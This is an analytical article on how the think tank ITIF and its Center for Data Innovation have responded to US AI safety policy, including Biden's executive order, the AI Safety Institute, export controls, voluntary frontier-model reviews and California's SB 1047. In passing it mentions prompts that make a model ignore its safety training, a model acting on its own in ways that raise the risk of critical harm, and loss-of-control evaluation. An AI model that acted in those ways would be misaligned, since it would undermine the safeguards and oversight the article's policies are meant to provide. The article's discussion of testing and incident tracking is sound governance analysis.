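# ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation on US AI safety legislation and executive action

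## The two organisations and their general view of AI rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), founded by Robert D. Atkinson in 2006, is a think tank in Washington, DC, that studies technology and economic policy and presses lawmakers to adopt its recommendations. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, meaning a charitable or educational nonprofit that is exempt from tax under US law, and it calls itself nonpartisan. The Center for Data Innovation is the part of ITIF that works on data and artificial intelligence. It has its own website and publishes most of ITIF's statements on AI, but it does not speak independently of ITIF, since the same man runs both.

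ITIF says public policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation", and it professes a "considered faith in markets". It is not libertarian, though, because it also wants government to pay for research, train workers and back particular industries. It counts among its successes a regional innovation programme in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chipmaking.

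### People and money

Atkinson was president for twenty years and is now a senior fellow who still writes about AI. His staff page, ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*, lists an October 2026 commentary against "techno-doom panics" and a debate the same month in which he opposed the motion that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Daniel Castro, who joined in 2007, succeeded him as president on May 4, 2026. According to ITIF (2026), the board chose him unanimously. Castro also founded the Center and, according to ITIF's *Daniel Castro*, still directs it. Earlier in his career, he audited computer security at federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office.

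Hodan Omaar wrote many of the Center's statements on AI policy, including its criticism of the California and New York AI safety laws. ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* now lists her as a former senior policy manager, and her last publication there dates from April 2026. ITIF (2026) announced on June 1 that Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who had just served three terms in the Virginia House of Delegates, was joining as associate director of AI policy. Her background in state lawmaking is unusual for a think tank that wants Congress to override many state AI laws. She had founded the Virginia legislature's technology caucus and, according to ITIF's *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*, was vice chair of a national task force of state legislators on AI, cybersecurity and privacy.

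ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about sixty donors that each gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not OpenAI. Telephone companies, drug makers, Walmart, Disney, several trade associations, a few family foundations and one anonymous donor are also listed. The list omits amounts, so readers cannot tell which companies gave just over $10,000 and which gave much more. A gift just over $10,000 would have covered about 0.2 per cent of ITIF's total expenses in a year labelled 2021, which Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax-return figures, puts at about $5.3 million. Google also sponsored a Center event in January 2026, according to ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation*.

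The obvious criticism is that ITIF speaks for the technology industry. Its donor list makes the suspicion reasonable, and so do some of its examples. Its main report on AI and precaution, from 2019, defends Google Street View, Uber and Amazon's facial recognition service, all products of companies now on the list. The list covers only the latest year, so it does not show who funded ITIF in 2019. The nearest thing to a reply is ITIF's general statement that it follows an internal code of ethics grounded in analytical rigour and editorial independence, and that it seeks out information that challenges its views. Outsiders have little means of checking this.

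Still, the funding does not show whether a given argument is sound. ITIF often claims, for example, that expensive approval procedures hurt startups more than large firms. If that is true, some of ITIF's biggest donors stand to gain from the procedures it opposes. Funding is more useful for judging which topics a think tank takes up, which examples it leaves out, and how far to trust figures that readers cannot check.

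The donors also disagree with one another. Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace at the frontier in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while ITIF opposes a slowdown. At Google, Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposed an independent body under federal oversight to set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. ITIF therefore cannot be repeating what all its donors want on these questions. The donors may well share an interest in low compliance costs and limited liability, so a sceptical reader should look hardest at ITIF's positions on those.

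### Two principles

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019) is the fullest statement of how ITIF thinks about AI rules. The report, which ITIF published under its own name rather than the Center's, contrasts two approaches.

ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation define the precautionary principle as the view that government should limit the use of a technology that may harm the public or the environment until those proposing it prove that it will not. In AI policy, this can mean a ban, such as the one civil liberties groups wanted on police use of facial recognition, or a requirement for approval before release. It can also mean conditions on use, as in a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before they capture a person's fingerprint or face scan.

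The innovation principle holds that most innovations benefit society and pose risks that are "modest and not irreversible", so companies may by default go ahead without asking permission. Government should regulate only where the potential harm is more than minor and it has reason to expect that market pressure, lawsuits and existing law will not be enough. It should then choose the rule that hinders innovation least.

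In their summary, Castro and McLaughlin tell policymakers to wait and craft solutions for specific problems "if they occur". Their definition sets a looser test, because it refers to potential harm and reasonable expectation, both of which can exist before anybody has been hurt. Much of what ITIF and the Center later asked for will surprise a reader who knows only the advice to wait.

Castro and McLaughlin's first argument for the innovation principle is that restricting a technology that would have done little harm deprives people of its benefits in the meantime. They cite bans on genetically modified crops, which they blame for higher food prices and for deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. They put the potential savings from driverless cars at $900 billion a year in the United States because there would be fewer crashes. They also argue that approval procedures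 suit AI badly because a system that keeps learning from new data might need a new approval every time it changed.

The costs are real, but the report's historical examples were chosen with hindsight. In 1982 a New Jersey town banned pedestrians from using a Sony Walkman while crossing the street, and in the 2000s privacy groups warned that radio chips in passports would become beacons for terrorists. Little came of these alarms. The report leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where early warnings proved right, and without such cases readers cannot judge how often early alarms are justified.

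The authors want government to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the stakes are much higher for a program that looks for eye disease than for one that recommends films. They think the Food and Drug Administration should deal with the eye program, since it already oversees AI in medical devices. They reject a proposal by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review major algorithms before release. They argue that having one agency for all algorithmic decisions makes no more sense than having one for all human decisions.

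On this view, existing law already covers many of the harms AI could cause. An employer who discriminates in hiring breaks the same law whether a manager or a piece of software picked the candidates. Castro and McLaughlin therefore place responsibility on the operator, the business that uses the system, rather than the developer who built it. That division made sense in 2019 because most AI products did one job. It works less well when thousands of businesses build on the same general-purpose model, which few of them can inspect. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, also exist before any business uses the model.

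The authors favour acting on harm once it appears, an approach they call algorithmic accountability. A regulator would ask whether consumers were injured, whether the operator had adequate controls to check that the system worked as intended, and whether the operator put the damage right. Penalties would rise with negligence and the severity of the harm, and there should be little or no penalty where there is no injury. As an example, they cite a mother in Illinois who sued the amusement park company Six Flags for scanning her son's thumbprint without consent. They thought the company should owe little, if anything. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a plaintiff did not have to show actual harm under the state's law.

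Castro has kept to this approach. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, written for the Center, Castro (2023) warned that many proposals for "responsible AI" would damage innovation. In September 2026, Castro wrote in *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?* that policymakers' central task is to maximise AI's benefits while managing its risks, not to prevent AI from causing harm.

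### A faulty insurance algorithm

An example from the Center shows how the two principles differ in practice. Omaar (2025), advising the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan, described the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in a fall at home and went into a nursing home for rehabilitation. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model called nH Predict to determine how long it would cover his care, and allegedly stopped paying too soon.

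Under the precautionary principle, UnitedHealthcare would have had to prove, before using the model, that it would not cut off patients who still needed care. That might mean running it on past patients' records, comparing its predictions with their actual recovery times, and submitting the results to a regulator, then repeating the process after each major update. Lokken would probably have been better off, but every patient and premium payer would have waited longer for whatever a working model could save. Those savings could be large. Omaar notes that administration accounts for nearly a third of US healthcare spending.

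Under the innovation principle, the insurer could start using the model immediately, subject to its contracts and to insurance law. If complaints came in, a regulator would apply the 2019 test, asking whether patients had lost coverage they were due, whether the insurer had been checking the model's predictions against real recoveries, and whether it had restored the payments and corrected the model. The penalty would be light if the insurer had caught the errors itself and heavy if it had never checked for them.

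Omaar wants to fix such systems rather than ignore or abandon them, and she suggests that the federal government fund research into techniques such as INVASE. In INVASE, one neural network picks out the patient details that may have driven a decision, and another checks how well those details account for the model's output. An outsider could then see what the model relied on without examining its internal workings.

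The innovation principle suits this case fairly well, because the harm falls on one patient at a time, a court can order the insurer to pay, and the errors can be traced in the records. But a 91-year-old man may not get back the rehabilitation he missed, and a patient whose coverage stops may never learn that software set the date. Penalties after the fact work only if someone records the failures. The Center seems to accept this, since in the same document Omaar asks the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to develop methods of post-deployment evaluation (measuring how a system behaves in real use) and to set up national databases of AI incidents.

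### Harm that nobody can undo

A policy of learning from mistakes does not work for harms that leave no second chance. If an AI system helped to start a pandemic or escaped human control altogether, there would be no opportunity for complaints, penalties and corrections afterwards.

Castro and McLaughlin partly concede this. They write that precaution "makes sense" for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic, and they limit the innovation principle to risks that are not irreversible. The principle therefore cannot settle how to treat the most advanced AI until someone decides whether that AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, which is a question of fact. They answered it in 2019 by calling Elon Musk's warnings nonsense and quoting two AI experts who thought a robot uprising absurd. That was weak evidence even then, and both experts spoke before today's general-purpose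 models existed.

ITIF argues that imagining a catastrophe is not enough to justify restricting a technology, because anyone can imagine one for any technology. It also argues that delay causes deaths, from diseases that could have been cured and crashes that could have been prevented. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead of a ban. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), he accepted that AI's risks warrant serious spending on security and testing, but denied that the claim of an imminent existential threat has a clear empirical basis.

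This is a stronger position, partly because it makes a concession. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a precaution, because it happens before the harm. The two sides still disagree about whether the tests should be compulsory and what should follow when a model does badly. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that experts have no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even for measuring a model's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. Without such methods, neither side can collect the evidence that some want to wait for, or say what test a developer would have to pass to give the proof of safety that others want.

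*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act later. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that this capacity takes years to build, so work on it must start before dangerous systems arrive. ITIF could accept most of this, but it differs on timing, because the work would have to start while the evidence of danger is still weak.

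### Frontier models, compute thresholds and preemption

Laws against severe AI risks usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. To define these models, lawmakers need a measure available early, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off in FLOPs, often 10^26, the figure in both President Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to reach it.

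The main advantage of a threshold based on training computation is that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the amount of computation doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from less computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also attaches duties to a model regardless of how people use it, and Castro and McLaughlin argued against that kind of rule.

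Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. ITIF called for preemption in AI as early as 2019. Washington, DC, required a licensed driver in the front seat of every autonomous vehicle, which shut out disabled people who could not drive, and Castro and McLaughlin wanted federal safety standards to replace such local laws. Congress could instead remove state laws before writing federal rules, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that there might be no working rules in the meantime.

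## Biden's executive order, the AI Safety Institute and advice to the Trump administration

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, the first big federal test of these ideas, on October 30, 2023. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies. Its main requirement for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company training a model above the 10^26 threshold had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

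For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster at that cut-off could reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed.

Biden's executive order gave many tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, including writing guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days. It did not require anyone to get permission to release a model. The Commerce Department then set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test models and develop safety standards.

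### Two readings of the same order

The Center welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it. Omaar said in *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* that the order "sets a clear course" and gave industry long-awaited guidance on red-teaming, watermarks and training data. She called its focus on AI adoption encouraging, because so many proposals dealt only with how AI might go wrong. She described the order as "advising" companies and did not mention its reporting requirements.

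Her doubts were technical, because the order called for standards on red-teaming, screening purchases of synthetic DNA and detecting AI-made content, and researchers were still working on all three. She wrote that policymakers often forget industry hasn't adopted some solutions because they "don't yet exist".

By March 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order and was asking for advice on an AI Action Plan. In the Center's submission, Omaar now described the order as "overwhelmingly focused on risk mitigation". She acknowledged that it had told agencies to use AI, but said government had to do more than "play defense".

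The two descriptions are compatible, because an order can contain some welcome measures on adoption and still be mostly about risk. Omaar had already complained in 2023 that the adoption measures needed far more money and detail. The order's text supports both readings. Its long section on safety contains many reporting duties and threat assessments, but it also directed the Defense and Homeland Security departments to test AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software.

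The change of emphasis is harder to explain from the order's text, which was the same in 2025 as in 2023. In her first statement, Omaar contrasted the order with proposals that dwell on what might go wrong, and in her second she came close to putting it among them. The administration she was addressing had changed. The 2023 statement is probably a better guide to the Center's view of Biden's order because it was about the order itself, while the later remark is one sentence in an argument for faster adoption.

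### Testing AI after its release

Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation wanted the Trump administration to "preserve but refocus" the AI Safety Institute rather than abolish it. She argued that someone in the federal government has to supply the technical standards on which rules depend. Otherwise, she said, states will write their own rules and companies will face conflicting demands.

The refocusing meant less attention to pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model before release, and more to post-deployment evaluation. Omaar accepted that the institute's early work on pre-release tests had value but thought it gave regulators little they could use. She cited California's SB 1047 as a bill that relied too heavily on predicted harms. Biden's order had already listed "post-deployment performance monitoring" among its principles.

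Besides the national incident database, she asked for a database of AI vulnerabilities and free testing tools. Castro provided most of the detail on the databases in *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, an April 2024 Center commentary that called on Congress to make the institute responsible for both.

Under Castro's scheme, if a hospital's AI software misread scans and patients were harmed, the report would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already collects reports on faulty medical devices. The report would now also record whether AI was the cause and which system was involved. Car-safety and consumer-product regulators would collect the same information in their fields. The institute would set a common format and combine the records, so that an analyst could spot one AI model behind failures in several industries. Castro would count only incidents that caused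 tangible harm. Omaar also suggested the National Transportation Safety Board as a model, which is more demanding because the board sends investigators to find out why an aircraft crashed.

Castro did not settle who would have to report or what would happen to a company that failed to do so. These questions matter because the FDA gets much of its information by legally requiring manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Existing databases would also miss some harms. The insurance algorithm in the Lokken case was probably not a medical device, so a report of a wrongly ended nursing-home stay would need a new database.

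The vulnerability database would record weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Its model is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which since 1999 has given each publicly known software flaw a standard name so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. Castro counted hundreds of organisations in 40 countries as partners in the programme. NIST gathers the entries in a public database. An AI entry might describe a phrasing that makes a model ignore its safety training, and a company building on that model could then add its own filter.

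Castro acknowledged that the comparison with software is imperfect. A software flaw usually sits in particular versions of a program, and the maker can issue a patch. A weakness in a model may show up under endless phrasings and may affect several companies' models at once. If a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Publishing details of a weakness too early would help attackers, so the institute would need rules on when to disclose them.

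For the free tools, Omaar pointed to software that federal security agencies had helped build. Malcolm analyses network traffic for suspicious activity, and Crossfeed checks whether an organisation's websites are open to attack. The National Security Agency's SELinux, which strengthens the security of an operating system, is now used around the world. Similar tools for AI would let a small firm test a model without paying for a specialist team. This is the easiest of the three requests to defend because it imposes no duty on anyone.

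The databases would be useful, but the Center's analogies do not support a general shift away from testing before release. The FDA tracks faulty devices, but it also reviews the riskier ones before they are sold. Crash investigators study aircraft that another agency certified before they carried passengers. In both fields, incident reports supplement earlier checks. Cars and ordinary software fit the Center's case better, because their makers can sell them without a regulator's prior approval. The Center's argument therefore depends on whether a frontier model is more like a car or an aircraft, which is still disputed.

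In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Rosen and Covino recount in *After Mythos* that Anthropic judged these abilities too dangerous for a public release. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first.

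An incident database would not have helped here, because it would have had nothing to record until the attacks happened. Only a test before release could give defenders a head start. The Center can reply that the company ran the tests voluntarily, and that laboratory tests miss much of what happens once millions of people use a system. Both points are right, but they are reasons to evaluate systems both before and after release. They don't justify moving effort away from testing before release when a test can detect a severe danger in advance.

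### The seven recommendations and the AI Action Plan

The institute was sixth on Omaar's list of seven priorities. Most of the others were about getting AI into use, with the government taking an active role. She proposed national "grand challenges" in industrial robotics and infrastructure. She also wanted the National AI Initiative Office, created in Trump's first term, to copy a British approach of scanning for promising uses, running pilots and scaling up what works.

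She also distinguished using AI for scientific discovery, such as finding a new drug, from using it for "structural transformation", by which she meant improving the systems that deliver discoveries to people, such as how hospitals allocate beds. She argued that the market would neglect structural transformation because the profits are less clear and the bureaucracy is worse.

Her proposed National Data Foundation would fund the creation of datasets, as the National Science Foundation funds research. She also wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write voluntary standard terms for procurement contracts, partly so that agencies would not default to the European Union's. One of the EU's clauses requires data to be complete and free of errors, which she considered often unnecessary or impossible.

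The White House published its plan on July 23, 2025. The table compares it with the Center's requests.

| The Center's request, March 2025 | The plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Speed up adoption through sector strategies and a well-funded National AI Initiative Office | **Partly.** Sector efforts and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), but a council of agencies' chief AI officers as coordinator |
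| Use AI to improve health care, disaster response and supply chains | **Partly.** Efforts in health care, energy and agriculture, with more weight on science and manufacturing |
| Promote AI exports while keeping targeted controls on adversaries | **Adopted.** Export packages for allies, tighter enforcement and new controls on chipmaking components |
| Create a National Data Foundation | **Not adopted.** Better scientific datasets, but no such institution |
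| Have OMB write standard AI contract terms | **Partly.** A shared procurement toolbox under another agency |
| Keep the AI Safety Institute, with post-deployment evaluation and two databases | **Partly.** A continuing role for the renamed institute and more sharing of vulnerability information, but no national incident database |
| Build AI partnerships in Africa and support open-source AI | **Partly.** Strong support for open models, but no African programme |

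The plan followed the Center's general direction more closely than its specific proposals. This is weak evidence that the Center influenced it, because the administration already favoured exports and fast adoption and, according to Brookings' *What to Make of the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), had received over 10,000 public comments. Adoption of the Center's more distinctive requests, such as the data foundation and the African partnerships, would have been better evidence, but the plan omitted them.

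The Center still welcomed the plan. In *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*, Omaar praised it for building infrastructure, removing "regulatory frictions" and promoting American exports. She added that Americans would support all this only if they saw lower energy bills, better health care and better public services. She did not mention the missing databases. The next day, a White House press release on the technology industry's support for the plan cited her statement, according to ITIF's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). It is a little awkward for a think tank that stresses its independence to appear in a list of industry endorsements.

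### Export controls and China

The plan most fully met the request on export controls, which had the weakest argument behind it. US export controls limit which advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment companies may sell to China. The Center had long disliked such measures. *Executive Order Will Help Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI*, Castro's response to Trump's first AI order in 2019, listed export restrictions among the "roadblocks or speed bumps" that the administration should resist.

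In 2025 Omaar accepted targeted controls on countries of concern but wrote that the current approach "doesn't meaningfully slow China's progress". Her main reason was that the controls target the chips best suited to training frontier models, while progress increasingly depends on inference, or running a model after training. Inference needs less raw computing speed but places heavier demands on memory, so older or weaker chips remain useful. She noted that Nvidia's H20, which China could still buy, outperformed the restricted H100 on some inference tasks, and that China had stockpiled older A100-class chips. Meanwhile, American firms were losing a huge market.

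She then asked for more controls, urging the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of them, to restrict components such as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging materials. She also wanted the bureau to apply US rules to any technology that uses American intellectual property, wherever a company makes it, and to go after intermediaries in countries such as Malaysia who pass on restricted equipment.

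One version of this position is coherent. If controls fail because they leak, the government can either stop the leaks or give up on controls, and it makes sense to stop leaks to China while selling freely to friendly countries. Restricting memory even fits the point about inference, since inference needs memory most.

But Omaar's two complaints lead to different conclusions about the controls. If the problem is leaks, the controls could slow China once the leaks are fixed, and are worth more than she allowed. If the problem is that China already has enough chips for inference, fixing the leaks will achieve much less. She also counted lost sales as a serious cost of the existing controls, but proposed wider ones without estimating how many more sales they would lose or how much they would annoy the allies whose firms make the components.

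Her list of gaps to close also omits the H20, even though she had just described that gap and the article she cited on the chip is titled "Ban the H20". A ban would have hurt Nvidia, an ITIF donor, while controls on components would mostly hurt its Chinese competitors. The omission deserves scrutiny, but it doesn't prove that money shaped the recommendation. Wanting to protect American market share would explain it just as well.

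The claims about chips soon became outdated. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, a month after the submission, then said in July that it would grant them. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. These reversals make it hard to credit or blame any one policy for China's progress.

In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* put China's leading models roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimate supports Omaar's claim that controls have not kept China far from the frontier, but not her stronger claim that they hardly slow China at all, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Some of her own evidence suggests that controls do slow China, since firms would not stockpile chips and route equipment through third countries if going without made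 no difference. The growth of inference may even make controls more effective, because serving AI agents to millions of customers takes an enormous number of chips, even for a company that has already trained a good model.

The US government has begun to apply export controls to AI models as well as chips. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that new controls that month forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to one of its models. The Center did not foresee this in its 2025 advice, which dealt with hardware.

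### Cyber defence and voluntary reviews

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and FedScoop reported that its primary role appeared largely unchanged. The Center for Data Innovation therefore got the first half of what it had asked for. Large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, continued to submit models voluntarily for security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

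After the Mythos announcement, the Center itself called for the government to work more with developers on dangerous abilities. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, which the Center published on April 17, Kertai and Castro (2026) argued that Washington had concentrated on protecting AI systems and neglected the danger of AI attacks on everything else. They wanted agencies and frontier developers to test models together against realistic attack scenarios and share intelligence on new techniques. They also asked Congress for a one-time $500 million matching credit to pay for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

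This is quite different from the advice of 2025. Kertai and Castro asked for public money without waiting for a wave of AI-driven attacks on power stations, and joint testing can reveal what a model can do before criminals obtain a similar one. Their complaint about federal neglect is a little unfair to Biden, whose 2023 order required pilot projects of this kind.

The credit would also bring business to companies that sell frontier models, several of which fund ITIF. The public case for it is still decent. The Council on Foreign Relations argues separately for government help, because developers that want to sell shares to the public may find it hard to keep subsidising other people's security. Kertai and Castro's own cost argument is less precise. They compare the $500 million with cyberattack losses of tens of billions of dollars a year, but the FBI figures they cite include scams that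 no software patch would stop.

Six weeks later, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on AI innovation and security. He had put off an earlier signing on May 21, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop benchmarks for which models count as frontier models. Developers could then choose to give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and could work with the agencies to select those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The administration had reportedly considered making the reviews compulsory but dropped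 the idea.

The Center responded the same day through Maldonado, whose appointment ITIF had announced the day before. In *New Executive Order Takes Constructive Approach to AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), she supported the order and its partnership with frontier developers, and particularly praised its explicit rejection of mandatory licensing. The Center was therefore willing to support government review before release, as long as companies could refuse it.

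Others wanted that proviso removed. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had the right structure but should have been binding. Senator Josh Hawley (R-MO) said he would go further and pass the bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), which would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems.

A voluntary scheme can start while the tests are still crude, and it avoids writing bad tests into law, which Omaar worried about in 2023. Its weakness is that the developer with the most worrying results has the most reason not to take part. Large companies' record of volunteering is encouraging, but it is little guide to what a newer firm would do when short of money and racing to release a model.

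It soon became less clear whether the arrangement was voluntary. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). By mid-October the administration had still not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. If he is right, developers faced something close to what Maldonado had praised Trump for rejecting, without public rules to consult. Her statement predated these developments and addressed only the text of the order.

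CAISI changed its name again that autumn. On September 29 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and by October 12 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Citing The Information, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more say in decisions, but it could also make their findings look less independent of the president's politics.

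Some of CAISI's work now resembles what the Center asked for in 2025. NIST has issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, and a report on how AI is monitored after deployment and the difficulties involved. Neither document creates the national database that Castro and Omaar wanted.

Castro still supports the institution. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published on November 16, 2026, he included support for CAISSI and more federal spending on AI safety research in the agenda of a "pragmatic, pro-innovation coalition". He warned Congress against a populist coalition whose agenda included pauses in AI development and "expansive regulations" on model safety.

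## SB 1047, frontier-model laws, kill switches and pauses

California's legislature passed such an expansive bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have been the first in the country to require companies building large AI models to test them for safety, according to Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and the Center continued to cite it as an example of what to avoid.

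The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus expensive modified versions of them. It targeted "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; or other comparably grave harm. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

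Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down quickly, and publish a redacted safety protocol describing its tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Each year once the model was in use, the developer had to file a signed compliance statement and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor. It also had 72 hours to notify the attorney general of a safety incident, such as stolen weights or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. For the worst violations, the attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat, which would be $10 million and $30 million for a model with a computing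 cost of $100 million.

### The Center's objections

In February 2024, the month Wiener introduced the bill, the Center published its main article on it, Omaar's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. The article described a much harsher measure than the one Newsom vetoed.

| Omaar's objection, February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|
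| An undefined test catches cheaper models of "similar general capability" | **Gone.** Computing and cost thresholds only |
| Developers must certify before training, on pain of perjury, that a model will not be dangerous | **Gone.** They assess the model before release |
| Developers could face a felony charge if others misuse the model | **Gone.** Civil penalties |
| Developers must implement all guidance from federal, state and industry bodies | **Softened.** They must "consider" it |
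| Developers must be able to shut down every copy and derivative | **Narrowed.** Only those they control |
| Data centres must check on customers and be able to shut down their models | **Kept** |
| One state's rules would fragment the national market | **Kept**, though the bill yielded to federal law |

Omaar was right about the first version of SB 1047. Nobody can know before training what a model will be able to do, so requiring a developer to swear to it made little sense. Legislators then fixed most of what she had criticized, but when Newsom vetoed the bill, ITIF still referred readers to her February article on how it would hinder innovation, without mentioning that the bill had changed.

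In June 2024 Castro also signed a coalition letter to Wiener and the legislature, mostly alongside people from free-market groups. The signatories argued that the bill would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, which would slowly end open-source AI near the frontier. The final text required "reasonable care" instead, which is an improvement, although a developer that publishes its weights would still have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

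The letter also identified an oddity that remained in the bill. Because computing gets cheaper, the law could cover a company that spent $110 million on a model but not a rival that later trained an equal one for $90 million. A state agency would have reset the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million cost floor would have risen only with inflation.

In a statement for ITIF, Castro called the veto of SB 1047 the right decision and asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. He said the bill's safety measures lacked an evidence-based foundation and seemed disconnected from discussions in industry and academia. His complaint about evidence has some merit, since tests for dangerous abilities were immature. His complaint about disconnection is odd, because the bill let developers choose their own tests, and a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could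 compare its protocol with those of its competitors.

Wiener replied to critics in August 2024 that the bill required large developers to do what they had already promised. He thought the warnings about companies leaving California were empty, because the bill applied to any company doing business there. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), found that the bill created neither a licensing regime nor a ban on large training runs.

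Wiener had also doubted that Washington would act. Omaar disagreed and pointed to the new AI Safety Institute, but Wiener's prediction has held up better. The institute has relied on voluntary cooperation, and Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation had largely stalled by November 2026.

### Did SB 1047 rely only on tests before release?

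After the veto, the Center simplified its criticism of the bill. Omaar (2024) wrote in *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California* that the bill tried to identify risky systems "based solely on assessments made before deployment". In her advice to the Trump administration the following March, she said the bill was "based entirely on pre-deployment assessments" and required developers to predict harms before training began.

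This is wrong about the final bill. A developer would have had to submit compliance statements for as long as a model was in use, and to re-evaluate its safeguards and undergo an audit every year. The 72-hour reports are a form of the incident reporting that Omaar wants. A shutdown capability is useful mainly for a model that is already running. The campaign site for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, listed post-deployment monitoring among the precautions. Omaar's account had also changed by October 2025, when she objected that SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits.

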